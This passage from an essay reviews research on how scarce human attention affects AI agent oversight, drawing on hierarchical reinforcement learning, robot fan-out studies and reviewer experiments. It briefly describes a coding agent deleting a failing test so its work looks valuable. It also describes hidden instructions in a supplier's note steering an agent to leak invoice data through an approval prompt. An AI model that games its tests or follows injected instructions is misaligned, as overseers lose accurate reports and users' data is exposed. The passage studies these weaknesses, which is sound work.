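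Their rule for when to intervene takes three steps to derive. Let β be the probability that the option ends in the state it has just reached. With probability 1 − β it continues and is worth Q. With probability β the upper policy chooses again, which is worth V less the fee. Discounting affects all the terms alike, so it can be left out, and the expected value is

(1 − β)Q + β(V − η)

Collecting the terms that contain β gives

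Q − β(Q − V + η)

This is a straight line in β, so the best β is at one end of its range. If Q − V + η is positive, any chance of ending the option lowers the value, and β should be 0. If it is negative, β should be 1. The upper policy should therefore intervene only when

V − Q > η

The gain from a new choice must exceed η, the penalty for making it. When η is zero, this is the interruption rule of Sutton and colleagues. With a positive η, the upper policy leaves some options running even when another has a higher estimated value.

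Q and V already include the fees the upper policy expects to pay later, so they change when η changes. A further argument is needed to show that a higher price always means fewer interventions. Let R be the expected task reward and D the expected number of interventions, both discounted. Suppose policy 1 is best at the lower price η₁ and policy 2 is best at the higher price η₂. Each must do at least as well as the other at its own price:

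R₁ − η₁D₁ ≥ R₂ − η₁D₂

R₂ − η₂D₂ ≥ R₁ − η₂D₁

Adding the two lines and simplifying leaves

(η₂ − η₁)(D₁ − D₂) ≥ 0

Since η₂ is larger than η₁, D₂ cannot be larger than D₁. Raising η therefore never increases the number of interventions or, by the first line, the task reward. This is the clearest formal version of the claim that agents act autonomously for longer when oversight is costly.

For example, a delivery robot drifts off course after each new heading. It wastes no energy on the first step, 1 unit on the second, 2 on the third and so on, until the upper policy spends η units to set a new heading. With a new heading every d steps, drift and resetting together use an average of η/d + (d − 1)/2 units per step, and the best d is as follows.

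| Price of a new heading (η) | Steps between headings | Energy wasted per step | Fees per step | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 32 | 8 | 3.5 | 4 | 7.5 |

Each time the penalty for issuing a new heading quadruples, the robot runs unattended for twice as long. At a penalty of 8, a new heading is worth 7.5 after three steps and 8.5 after four, counting all later drift and penalties, so the upper policy waits for the fourth step. The upper policy is optimal at every penalty, but the robot wastes more energy as the penalty rises.

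The same mathematics applies to time budgets. Harb and colleagues began with a limit on total deliberation and replaced it with a penalty, η, because the problem with a fixed limit is hard to solve. The penalty then measures how much one more intervention would be worth to someone who has used up the budget. When a developer with a fixed hour for review starts more agents, each minute of attention has more competing uses, which has the same effect as a higher η.

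### The Atari experiments

Harb and colleagues trained their system on four Atari games with the cost η set at values from 0 to 0.03. Without a cost, the chance that an option would end at each step soon rose to 100 percent. Adding a cost lowered that chance, and a higher η generally lowered it further. In Amidar, where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, options ran along the corridors and ended at intersections, where the player had to choose a direction.

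The final scores were less regular. The table gives them for a version of the method that counts only the immediate fee when it adjusts how long options last.

| η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

Scores in all four games were highest with a penalty of 0.02 and lower at 0.03. A version that also took later penalties into account gave erratic results, with an Asterix score of 700 at one setting, 8,700 at another and 2,450 at the next higher setting. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each setting has only one score.

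In these experiments, a deliberation penalty often raised the task reward, although the argument above implies that it never should. That argument applies to optimal policies, and these systems were still learning. The scores don't count saved computation, so the penalty must have helped the systems learn. The experiments confirm that a higher penalty makes options last longer, but they don't show that longer options are good because they save computation.

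The same η also had different effects in different games because its effect depends on its size relative to the rewards. Games with large rewards need a larger η to make options last. By the same reasoning, a developer building a payment system should give an agent less autonomy than an equally busy developer building a prototype.

### Fixed intervals and the role of exploration

Learned options can fail by ending at every step, or by letting one option run for the whole episode. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) avoids both problems by fixing the interval in advance. In its method, HIRO, the upper policy sets a new goal every c steps. The goal is a change in the robot's position and posture, and the lower policy earns more reward the closer it gets to that goal.

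HIRO controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The robot reached the end of a maze in 99 percent of trials, pushed a block out of its way to reach a target in 92 percent, and pushed a block into a chasm to use as a bridge in 66 percent. A single policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

The upper policy in HIRO learns from records of past goals and their results, but the lower policy keeps changing, so a goal that once sent the robot left may now send it somewhere else. HIRO corrects for this by replacing the goal in each old record. It considers ten candidates and picks the one most likely to make the current lower policy act as the old one did. An orchestrator's experience with its subagents can become outdated in the same way when their models are upgraded, but the orchestrator usually has no such correction.

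Fixed intervals don't reflect scarce attention, because the designer chooses c and the upper policy isn't penalized for setting a new goal. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) examined the parts of HIRO to find out why leaving the lower policy alone helps. The upper policy might learn more easily because it makes fewer decisions, or because "go to that corner" is an easier action to learn about than a set of joint movements. The hierarchy might also explore better, since a robot that pursues a random goal for ten steps gets somewhere new, while one that twitches at random stays roughly where it is.

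To separate these explanations, they trained an ordinary one-level agent alongside the hierarchical one. It took 30 percent of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own. If hierarchy made learning itself easier, this agent should have lagged behind. Once its training added up rewards over several steps, it did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the maze.

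They then gave one-level agents better ways to explore. One method alternated between an agent pursuing the task and another pursuing random goals. The other switched at random among five agents that all pursued the task. Each method matched the hierarchical system on three of the four tasks. Switching agents at every step was usually worse than letting each run for a while.

Nachum and colleagues tested only fixed intervals and a small set of simulated robot tasks, so hierarchy may have other benefits elsewhere. But their result offers another reason for long unattended runs, which applies even if the manager isn't busy. It probably also explains part of the improvement in the Atari scores. The benefit arises while a system is learning, so it gives little reason to leave a fully trained subagent alone.

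### Adjustable prices and learned delegation

Recent work questions whether one fixed price is a good way to decide how long an option should run. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, make the price depend on the alternatives. For the option now running, it is

max(0, Q − the value of the best other option)

The penalty for ending the current option is high when that option is clearly best and zero when another is better, in which case the upper policy can switch at once. A system can't learn this penalty just by maximising its reward minus the penalty, because it would always set the penalty to zero. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train the penalty separately to match the formula.

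The new penalty was compared with a fixed one and with a 2025 method in which the penalty shrinks as an option runs for longer. In a simple world of four connected rooms, options trained without any penalty lasted 1.5 steps on average, and the agent took 27 steps to reach the goal. The duration-based penalty lengthened options to 27 steps, but this much longer autonomy slowed the agent, which needed 69 steps to reach the goal. With the new penalty, options lasted 3 steps and the agent needed only 19.

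The difference was larger when circumstances changed. In a task where a ball has to travel around obstacles, the researchers moved the goal after 250 training episodes. Over the next ten episodes, the system with the new penalty for intervening succeeded 52 percent of the time, against 18 percent with a fixed penalty and 15 percent with the duration-based penalty. Results varied widely among the ten runs of each method. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a fixed penalty still discourages intervention after the old plan has stopped working, while the new penalty falls as soon as the system's estimates reflect the change, though outdated estimates can delay this.

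This formula no longer represents a limited resource. It penalizes intervention only where intervening would be pointless, so the upper policy never has to accept a worse option to save effort. An overseer who is short of time sometimes has to, because reviewing an agent takes just as long when the agent has gone wrong.

In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) apply similar accounting to choosing who does a task. In their model, an agent can do the task at its own cost or pay a smaller fee to pass it on. They trained a small coordinating network to assign school mathematics problems to three fixed language models. The coordinator could use the strongest and most expensive model, pass the problem to a weaker one, or pass it on again to the weakest. Each handoff cost 5 percent of the price of the solution.

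The trained coordinator relied mostly on the middle model. It cost 3.3 cents per batch of 32 problems and answered 98.2 percent correctly, while always using the strongest model cost 6.3 cents and answered 97.1 percent correctly. The gain in accuracy may be partly due to the test design. The researchers stored one answer per model for each problem, so calling the strongest model again would return the same wrong answer, while the coordinator could try another model.

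A freer version let any model pass work to any other and let several answer at once. On the same problems, it cost 4.3 cents and got 96.1 percent right, while the simple chain cost 2.4 cents and got 98.6 percent right. The freer version may have done worse because its coordinator had to learn about 189 combinations of actions instead of three routes.

Lu and colleagues show that a system can learn to delegate when doing the work is expensive. But their model assumes that every agent knows what all the others can do and what they charge, and in the experiment the coordinator automatically learned whether each answer was correct, so oversight was never scarce. The orchestrators described earlier have to spend tokens to get that information, if they can get it at all.

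### Why safety oversight is different

In the model of Harb and colleagues, η is the penalty for making a new decision. Noticing that a decision is needed carries no penalty, because the agent checks the termination condition at every step. An overseer, by contrast, usually has to do the review before knowing whether it was needed.

Suppose that 5 percent of subagents go badly wrong, that catching one saves 100 units, and that a review costs 8. An upper policy that can detect which subagents are in trouble intervenes only in those cases, at an average cost of 0.4 units per subagent. An overseer that can't tell them apart would spend 8 units per subagent to save an average of 5, so its best choice is to review none of them. Its average loss is then 5 units per subagent, more than twelve times as much. A review costs the same in both cases, but the overseer without this information gives every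 subagent full autonomy, including those that needed intervention.

The values in the intervention rule can also be wrong in a way that more training won't correct, because both levels learn them from the reward. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and the reward depends on the tests passing, its work looks valuable, so the rule gives no reason to intervene. Feudal learning has a related weakness, because reward hiding trains workers to satisfy the order they received and information hiding keeps them from knowing its purpose. A manager in a maze can at least confirm that the worker reached the right region, but an orchestrator often has only the worker's own report.

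These experiments also cover only one part of an agent's freedom, the time between checks. Harb and colleagues and Ammoura and colleagues let every option start in any state, so their systems could not narrow what an option was allowed to do when the penalty for intervening rose.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a setting closer to safety oversight. At each step, an agent chooses to act or ask, and a human chooses to trust or oversee it. The human can change the agent's action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Both receive the same reward, which includes a penalty for asking, a penalty for overseeing and a large penalty for an unsafe action.

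In one test, researchers trained an agent to cross a grid, added lava to the grid, and then trained the two players to work together. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1, and stepping into lava carried a penalty of 50. For a single step considered alone, asking for help is worthwhile when the chance of lava exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4 percent. If scarce oversight made the penalties for asking and overseeing ten times higher, the pair would accept ten times the risk, with the agent acting alone up to a 4 percent chance of lava.

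They also consider a strict rule against unsafe actions. If unsafe actions can be avoided, the players can find the way to do so that needs the least oversight, and a higher cost of oversight can't lead them to accept more risk. The rule requires someone to specify which actions are unsafe in every state, which is easy when the hazard is lava and much harder when the task is a vague request to tidy up a customer database.

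In the lava test, the players learned to avoid every violation, and the share of steps with an intervention fell from about half to 28 percent. They learned by making mistakes, and violations started at about 15 percent. Such mistakes are acceptable in a simulation but not with real customer records. Another test used office-style tasks, with language models playing both the agent and the human.

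Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking does not leave the human worse off. When the human and the agent have identical rewards, this is almost true by definition. If each also has private incentives worth up to κ per step, the human's loss can reach 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, as in their grid, and κ at 0.1, the penalty for asking a single question, the limit is 40, nearly as bad as stepping into the lava. The arrangement also protects people only from agents that are willing to ask, because the human cannot stop an agent that acts without asking.

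## Experiments on how many machines one person can supervise

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, researchers set the penalty for intervening. A person's attention is already limited, so experiments with people vary how many machines each person supervises. Most have used robots or drones. *GURU* (2026) explains that civil rules in the United States let one person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, and that military drones have normally needed at least one operator each. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tested a system in which one commander supervises several aircraft, in some trials with communications down.

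### Neglect time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), start from the way a robot's performance declines when nobody attends to it. Neglect time, NT, is how long the robot works before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time, IT, is how long a person needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do and give the instruction. A full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the robot occupies the person for IT of it, which is a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the person's attention. Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at once, is the inverse of that fraction:

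FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a robot can run alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. The fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. After helping the first robot, the person spends 2 minutes on each of the other five and returns just as the first one's 10 minutes run out.

Rearranging the equation gives NT = (FO − 1) × IT. With interaction time fixed, a person can run more machines only by leaving each one alone for longer. If each interaction takes 2 minutes, a person running 11 robots leaves each alone for 20 minutes, and a person running 20 leaves each alone for 38. This is the time budget from the opening section, rewritten for a single cycle.

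Neglect time rises when a robot improves, but also when its owner accepts worse work. For example, if a robot's performance starts at 100 percent and falls by 2 points a minute, a person who requires at least 80 percent can leave it alone for 10 minutes and run six such robots. If the minimum is 60 percent, the same person can leave each robot alone for 20 minutes and run 11. If the person lowered the minimum because there were too many robots to look after, the extra 10 minutes are scarcity-driven delegation, which can't be detected from the fan-out figure alone.

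A longer neglect time is also not always worth having. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slow robot can run alone for longer just because it takes longer to reach an obstacle. A robot that needed its instructions in formal logic might work unattended for hours, but writing the instructions could take as much attention as the robot saved. Developers who write long plans for their coding agents run the same risk.

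Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* (2004) by having people search simulated mazes with 18 robots available. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, others bounced off and continued, and the best planned a route around the obstacles they could see. All three types had the same controls. The planners stayed active 3.3 times as long after each command as the simplest robots, and people kept 3.5 times as many of them moving (an average of 5.1, compared with 1.5). In mazes with fewer obstacles, people kept nine planners moving.

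Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving robots random goals and waiting for them to stop. The figures were too high because real users stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave a robot shorter trips than it could manage because they didn't trust it. So how long users left a robot alone depended on their judgment as well as the robot's ability, even in a game where robots could not crash.

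### Counting the time machines spend waiting

The fan-out equation assumes that the person turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention, WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the robot in the example above waits 2 minutes, its fan-out falls from 6 to 10/(2 + 2) + 1 = 3.5. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell call the second cause a loss of situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next.

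The formula counts each minute a vehicle waits as a minute of the operator's time. That is reasonable when an idle operator overlooks a problem, since the operator's minute is wasted. It is harder to justify when vehicles wait in a queue, because the operator is working on another vehicle and that work already counts as interaction.

Their experiment had 12 participants, most with military or piloting experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Three people worked with a text table of the schedule, three with a graphical timeline, and three with a timeline that also warned of busy periods and suggested changes. The last three used management by exception, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Each participant did one half-hour session with seven unexpected changes of plan and another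 with 13.

Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, 63 percent of it in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. They accounted for an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds spent in queues. Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only if the operator was doing nothing else at the time, so these drones waited while the operator was free to help. Some circled over a target because the operator had forgotten to fire, and others flew into a danger zone.

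Including the waits cut the predicted capacity in the busier session by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The reduction was 36 percent even with management by exception, which should have removed most of the queueing. The suggestions backfired because operators became absorbed in smoothing out future busy periods and lost track of the drones they were supervising.

These percentages are rough because only three people used each display. They also describe a calculated limit, because everyone in the study supervised exactly four drones. But the pattern matters for anyone who lets agents proceed unless stopped. Removing the approvals saved operators time but didn't keep them aware of what the drones were doing, and operators can't use the extra time to help a drone if they don't know it is in trouble.

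Calculations based on spare time can also overstate how many robots one person can supervise. At a fan-out of 6, the person in the example is busy every minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance suffered badly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Staying within that limit would allow about four robots. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), robots learning to handle test tubes needed 42 seconds of help in every 1,365 seconds of work, so ten of them would occupy one operator for 31 percent of the time. That estimate comes with a warning that the average does not limit how many robots call for help at once or how long they wait.

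A system can try to direct the operator to the machine that most needs attention. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes one such method, Fleet-DAgger, which prioritizes the robots with the highest risk or uncertainty, though it assumes identical robots and ignores network delays. Olsen and Goodrich had foreseen that ranking robots by lack of progress would keep putting one with a broken wheel at the top, even when the best thing to do is abandon it.

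### What people do with larger teams

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) varied the number of robots each person supervised, whereas Cummings and Mitchell kept the number of drones fixed. It is therefore the most direct test of whether scarce attention leads people to leave machines alone. Twelve people each ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, in varying order, to fetch objects from a maze. After eight minutes the maze exploded, destroying any robots still inside. The robots could not do the job alone because the operator had to find a city on a map for each pickup.

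With more robots, people left each one alone for much longer, but their interactions were only 2.3 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. Crandall and Cummings give two explanations for the longer gaps between interactions. People with few robots micromanaged, changing a robot's route whenever it seemed to behave oddly, while people with many let robots run until they reached their goals. People with many robots also sent them deeper into the maze, so the journeys took longer.

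The change in micromanagement is a nearly pure case of scarcity-driven delegation. The people, robots and controls stayed the same, but operators stopped making corrections that they made when they had time. The longer journeys differ because a robot on a long errand needs no new instructions for a while. The study doesn't show how much each change contributed, so the whole increase can't be attributed to scarce attention.

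Teams of six and eight robots collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although the objects were farther away. The larger teams also lost more robots, and their operators became worse at choosing which robot to help next. The best results came with four to six robots.

That result let Crandall and Cummings check the equations. The basic equation predicted a higher fan-out when the measurements came from sessions with more robots, because neglect time had risen. An estimate of how many machines people can handle, if based on how long they leave them alone, therefore partly reflects how many they already have. Adding waiting time made the predictions steadier but put them below what people achieved, as one would expect if the formula counts queues twice.

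This research has not produced a single number that applies everywhere. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled from one to 12 aircraft. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) also treats the limit as dependent on the task, the controls and the machines' behaviour. Researchers still use fan-out to estimate the largest number of drones one person can control, according to *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for drone fleets.

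### Separating ability from trust

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) traces the equation's errors to neglect time, which mixes how long the robot can work by itself with how long the person thinks it can. The paper replaces neglect time with a separate quantity for each. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out. The further the person's estimate is from the truth, the further actual fan-out falls below that limit.

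The robot that works well alone for 10 minutes and then needs a 2-minute interaction illustrates why. A person who thinks it can work alone for only 4 minutes will return too early and can handle only 4/2 + 1 = 3 robots. A person who has six robots, thinks each can work alone for 20 minutes, and waits that long to return will leave every robot stalled for 10 minutes of each 22-minute cycle, so on average only about three of the six are working.

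In one study, a new model predicted fan-out more accurately than the two most common older models, which both overestimated it. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a different test environment.

The split would also help isolate the effect of scarce attention. Better models lengthen the time an agent can work alone, and trust lengthens the time people think it can. If an overseer leaves an agent alone for an hour while believing that it needs checking after 20 minutes, neither ability nor trust explains the extra 40 minutes. An experiment on coding agents could ask people how long they think an agent can work unchecked, then vary how many agents they have to supervise.

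### Handing the supervision to an orchestrator

Fan-out counts machines that a person handles one by one, so the effort grows in proportion to their number. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* contrasts this with a formation that follows a single lead robot. The person steers the leader, and adding followers takes no extra effort.

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) applies this reasoning to language-model agents. The effort of directing k groups of agents grows at least in proportion to k, so Zhou proposes that the person deal with one orchestrator, which directs the groups and summarizes their work. For example, to plan a trip to San Francisco, the user agrees on goals for the flight, hotel and itinerary, and the orchestrator assigns them to subagents. A verifier checks each goal against conditions set beforehand. If the flight lands too late for an evening show, the display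 marks the conflict and suggests fixes, and only the affected work pauses.

If a user spends 2 minutes checking each of 20 subagents, one round takes 40 minutes, while reading a single summary might take 5. But the other 35 minutes of checking either move to the orchestrator or don't happen. The verifier can test whether a flight lands before a show, but not a condition that neither the user nor the orchestrator thought to include, such as a grandparent's need for a hotel with a lift. Zhou had not yet tried the design on users, so its effect on their workload or mistakes is unknown.

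In robot experiments, Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that people need to command machines in groups to run very large teams. The study also found that commanding groups makes it harder to see and direct any individual machine.

### Developers with several coding agents

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers in June 2026 and found the same problem the drone operators had. The developers most often missed errors and requests for clarification. One would come back to a session and find it "stuck there". ParallelPilot, the dashboard mentioned in the opening section, identifies which tasks can run in parallel, logs each session and flags sessions that need attention.

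In the controlled study, each of the 16 developers worked on one project with the tool and another without it. They had 20 minutes and six tickets for each project.

| Average per developer | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Most agents run at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
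| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The changes in the first four rows were statistically significant, and those in the last two were not. With 16 people, the study could have missed a small improvement in control. But the developers also reported no clear improvement in how easy the work was to verify. Nine saw no difference, four preferred the tool and three preferred working without it.

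Some developers said tracking the agents by hand had forced them to think about what each one was doing. With the dashboard they no longer had to, which one described as "giving up my internal representation". Another noticed that they tended to keep moving forward instead of asking follow-up questions. The tool reduced the time agents waited unnoticed, but developers lost some of the knowledge they need when stepping in.

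The economic models left open whether overseers who gain capacity would use it to take back decisions they had delegated or to run more agents. These developers ran more agents, with no clear gain in control. Long and colleagues didn't measure how much freedom each agent had, but these results hardly suggest closer supervision. They also didn't require anyone to review or merge the code, so the extra tickets may contain extra errors. They tested the planning, logging and alerts as a package, so the results don't show which of them helped.

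### From drones to software

Waiting usually does much less harm to a coding agent's task than to a drone's. A waiting aircraft keeps burning fuel and may fly into danger, while a paused agent keeps its files and its place in the task. A developer can therefore run more agents than the limit given by the fan-out equation and let some sit idle. This weakens the link between scarce attention and autonomy, because people who are short of time can safely pause agents instead of letting them act alone. Pausing doesn't help when an agent is repairing a website that is down, or when other agents need its results.

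The equations also treat machines as independent, but coding agents often aren't. For 14 of the 16 developers in the ParallelPilot study, agents had previously made overlapping or conflicting edits. An agent left alone for longer can therefore create work in another session.

A bigger difference is that software leaves work behind to review. A drone operator rarely needs to go back over the last hour of level flight, so the interaction takes about as long however long the drone flew alone. A coding agent that has run for an hour has an hour's changes to check. Suppose dealing with it takes 2 minutes plus b minutes for each minute it worked unattended. Then

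FO = NT / (2 + b × NT) + 1

One person can supervise at most 1/b + 1 agents, however long each agent runs, where b is the hours of review needed per hour of agent work. If each hour of work needs 12 minutes of review, b is 0.2 and the limit is six agents.

| Minutes left alone | Fan-out if each interaction takes 2 minutes | Fan-out if review grows with the work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 31 | 5.3 |
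| 600 | 301 | 5.9 |

Longer runs therefore let a developer supervise many more agents only if review time doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the run, for example because the developer relies on tests or reads only a sample of the code. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At best, each minute of writing requires 3.5 minutes of reading, so a developer who reads everything can supervise at most 1.3 agents. Agents also spend time searching and running tests, which raises this limit somewhat, but developers who keep three agents busy are almost certainly not reading all the code.

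Software errors are also harder to see. When a simple maze robot got stuck, it stopped, so its neglect time had a visible end. A coding agent that has misunderstood a requirement can keep writing plausible code and passing its own tests, and a dashboard will show it as running and then as completed. Olsen and Goodrich described a milder version of this problem, in which a robot closing in on its target may be heading into a dead end. A coding agent's neglect time may run out long before anyone knows, so a fan-out calculated from finished tickets will be too high by an amount nobody has measured.

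## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

Someone who approves an agent's requests without reading them gives it latitude without deciding to. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality in this way once the volume of AI output persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. Several experiments have measured how often reviewers miss an agent's mistakes. Most gave every participant the same amount to review, so they show how weak review can be but not whether a shortage of time weakens it.

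An older explanation for why reviewers miss errors doesn't depend on how much they have to review. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which pointed out that when a machine takes over routine work, people become its supervisors but lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later researchers found that people grow complacent about machines that usually work. They also described automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. Both can affect a reviewer who has plenty of time, so a missed error is not in itself evidence that time was short.

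### Planted defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build six small features with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two it passed the checks but contained a defect. Participants' work had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

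Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent. The rate varied widely between tasks, but participants' confidence that the code met all the requirements hardly changed.

| Task | Hidden defect | Defects fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class timetable | Merges back-to-back classes into one | 8% | 4.1 |
| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | 25% | 4.1 |
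| Equipment status | Keeps a machine's first reading, not its latest | 33% | 4.0 |
| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest made | 45% | 4.3 |
| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 50% | 3.8 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 75% | 4.5 |

Each rate comes from only 11 or 12 people, so the ranking is rough. But participants were clearly overconfident, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained.

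Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "oversight". Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is the checking an observer can see, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory checks. In 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases participants examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They misread that evidence in five cases and recognised the defect in the other 30, fixing it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

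The billing task shows how a sensible check can miss an error. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who tested a cancelled charge was checking a real risk but would have seen nothing wrong. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero.

An activity log is therefore a poor measure of supervision. A log of these sessions would record extra checking in 92 percent of cases, although 61 percent of the defects survived. The amount of typing is also a misleading measure. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62 percent of the task not typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it, perhaps because the first group was reading and thinking.

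Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. This fits the idea that hurried reviewers miss more, but fixing a defect also takes time, and participants decided how long to spend. The closest evidence on scarce time comes from 12 interviews held beforehand, in which one person said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." Others checked less because little was at stake or the agent had done well so far, which are reasons to give an agent latitude even when there is plenty of time.

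Participants fixed 28 percent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing the results of their first three tasks. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they targeted them and interpreted the results better. Some of this improvement may have come from ordinary practice. Programming skill also seemed to help, since advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners fixed 17 percent. Experience with AI agents made no difference. How much an overseer can check therefore depends on skill as well as time.

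Seeing a failure may also make reviewers more attentive, though only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from just six people, so the real drop could be much smaller.

### What an approval prompt leaves out

Even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt omits what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request appears harmless because the recipient is on the approved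 list and the file name looks ordinary.

In one experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four interfaces.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
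| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of rearranging them is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the rearranged version reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Neither version did better when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps.

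Reading the fullest display took twice as long as reading the short description. Suppose 200 requests arrive in an hour, 20 of them harmful, and treat the median times as averages. With the short description, one reviewer can answer all 200 in 54 minutes and approves 11 harmful ones. With the fullest display, the reviewer can answer only 108 in the hour. About three harmful requests go ahead if the other 92 wait, but about 12 do if those 92 run without review, which is no better than with the short description. When there are more requests than a reviewer has time for, a fuller display reduces harm only if unreviewed requests wait or the riskiest ones are reviewed first.

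Real reviewers may do worse than these volunteers. Hossain and colleagues point out that harmful requests are much rarer outside the laboratory, so reviewers are more likely to respond out of habit.

### Deciding in advance

People could save review time by setting rules before the agent starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared this with two alternatives. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

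The first group approved or refused each action. In the second group, an automated reviewer let through eight actions, all necessary, and referred the other ten to the user. The third group wrote one rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
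|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules blocked the least overreach. The difference from approving every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from automated review did not. The rules also didn't reliably save time compared with approving every action, though they might over a longer period, because people write them only once.

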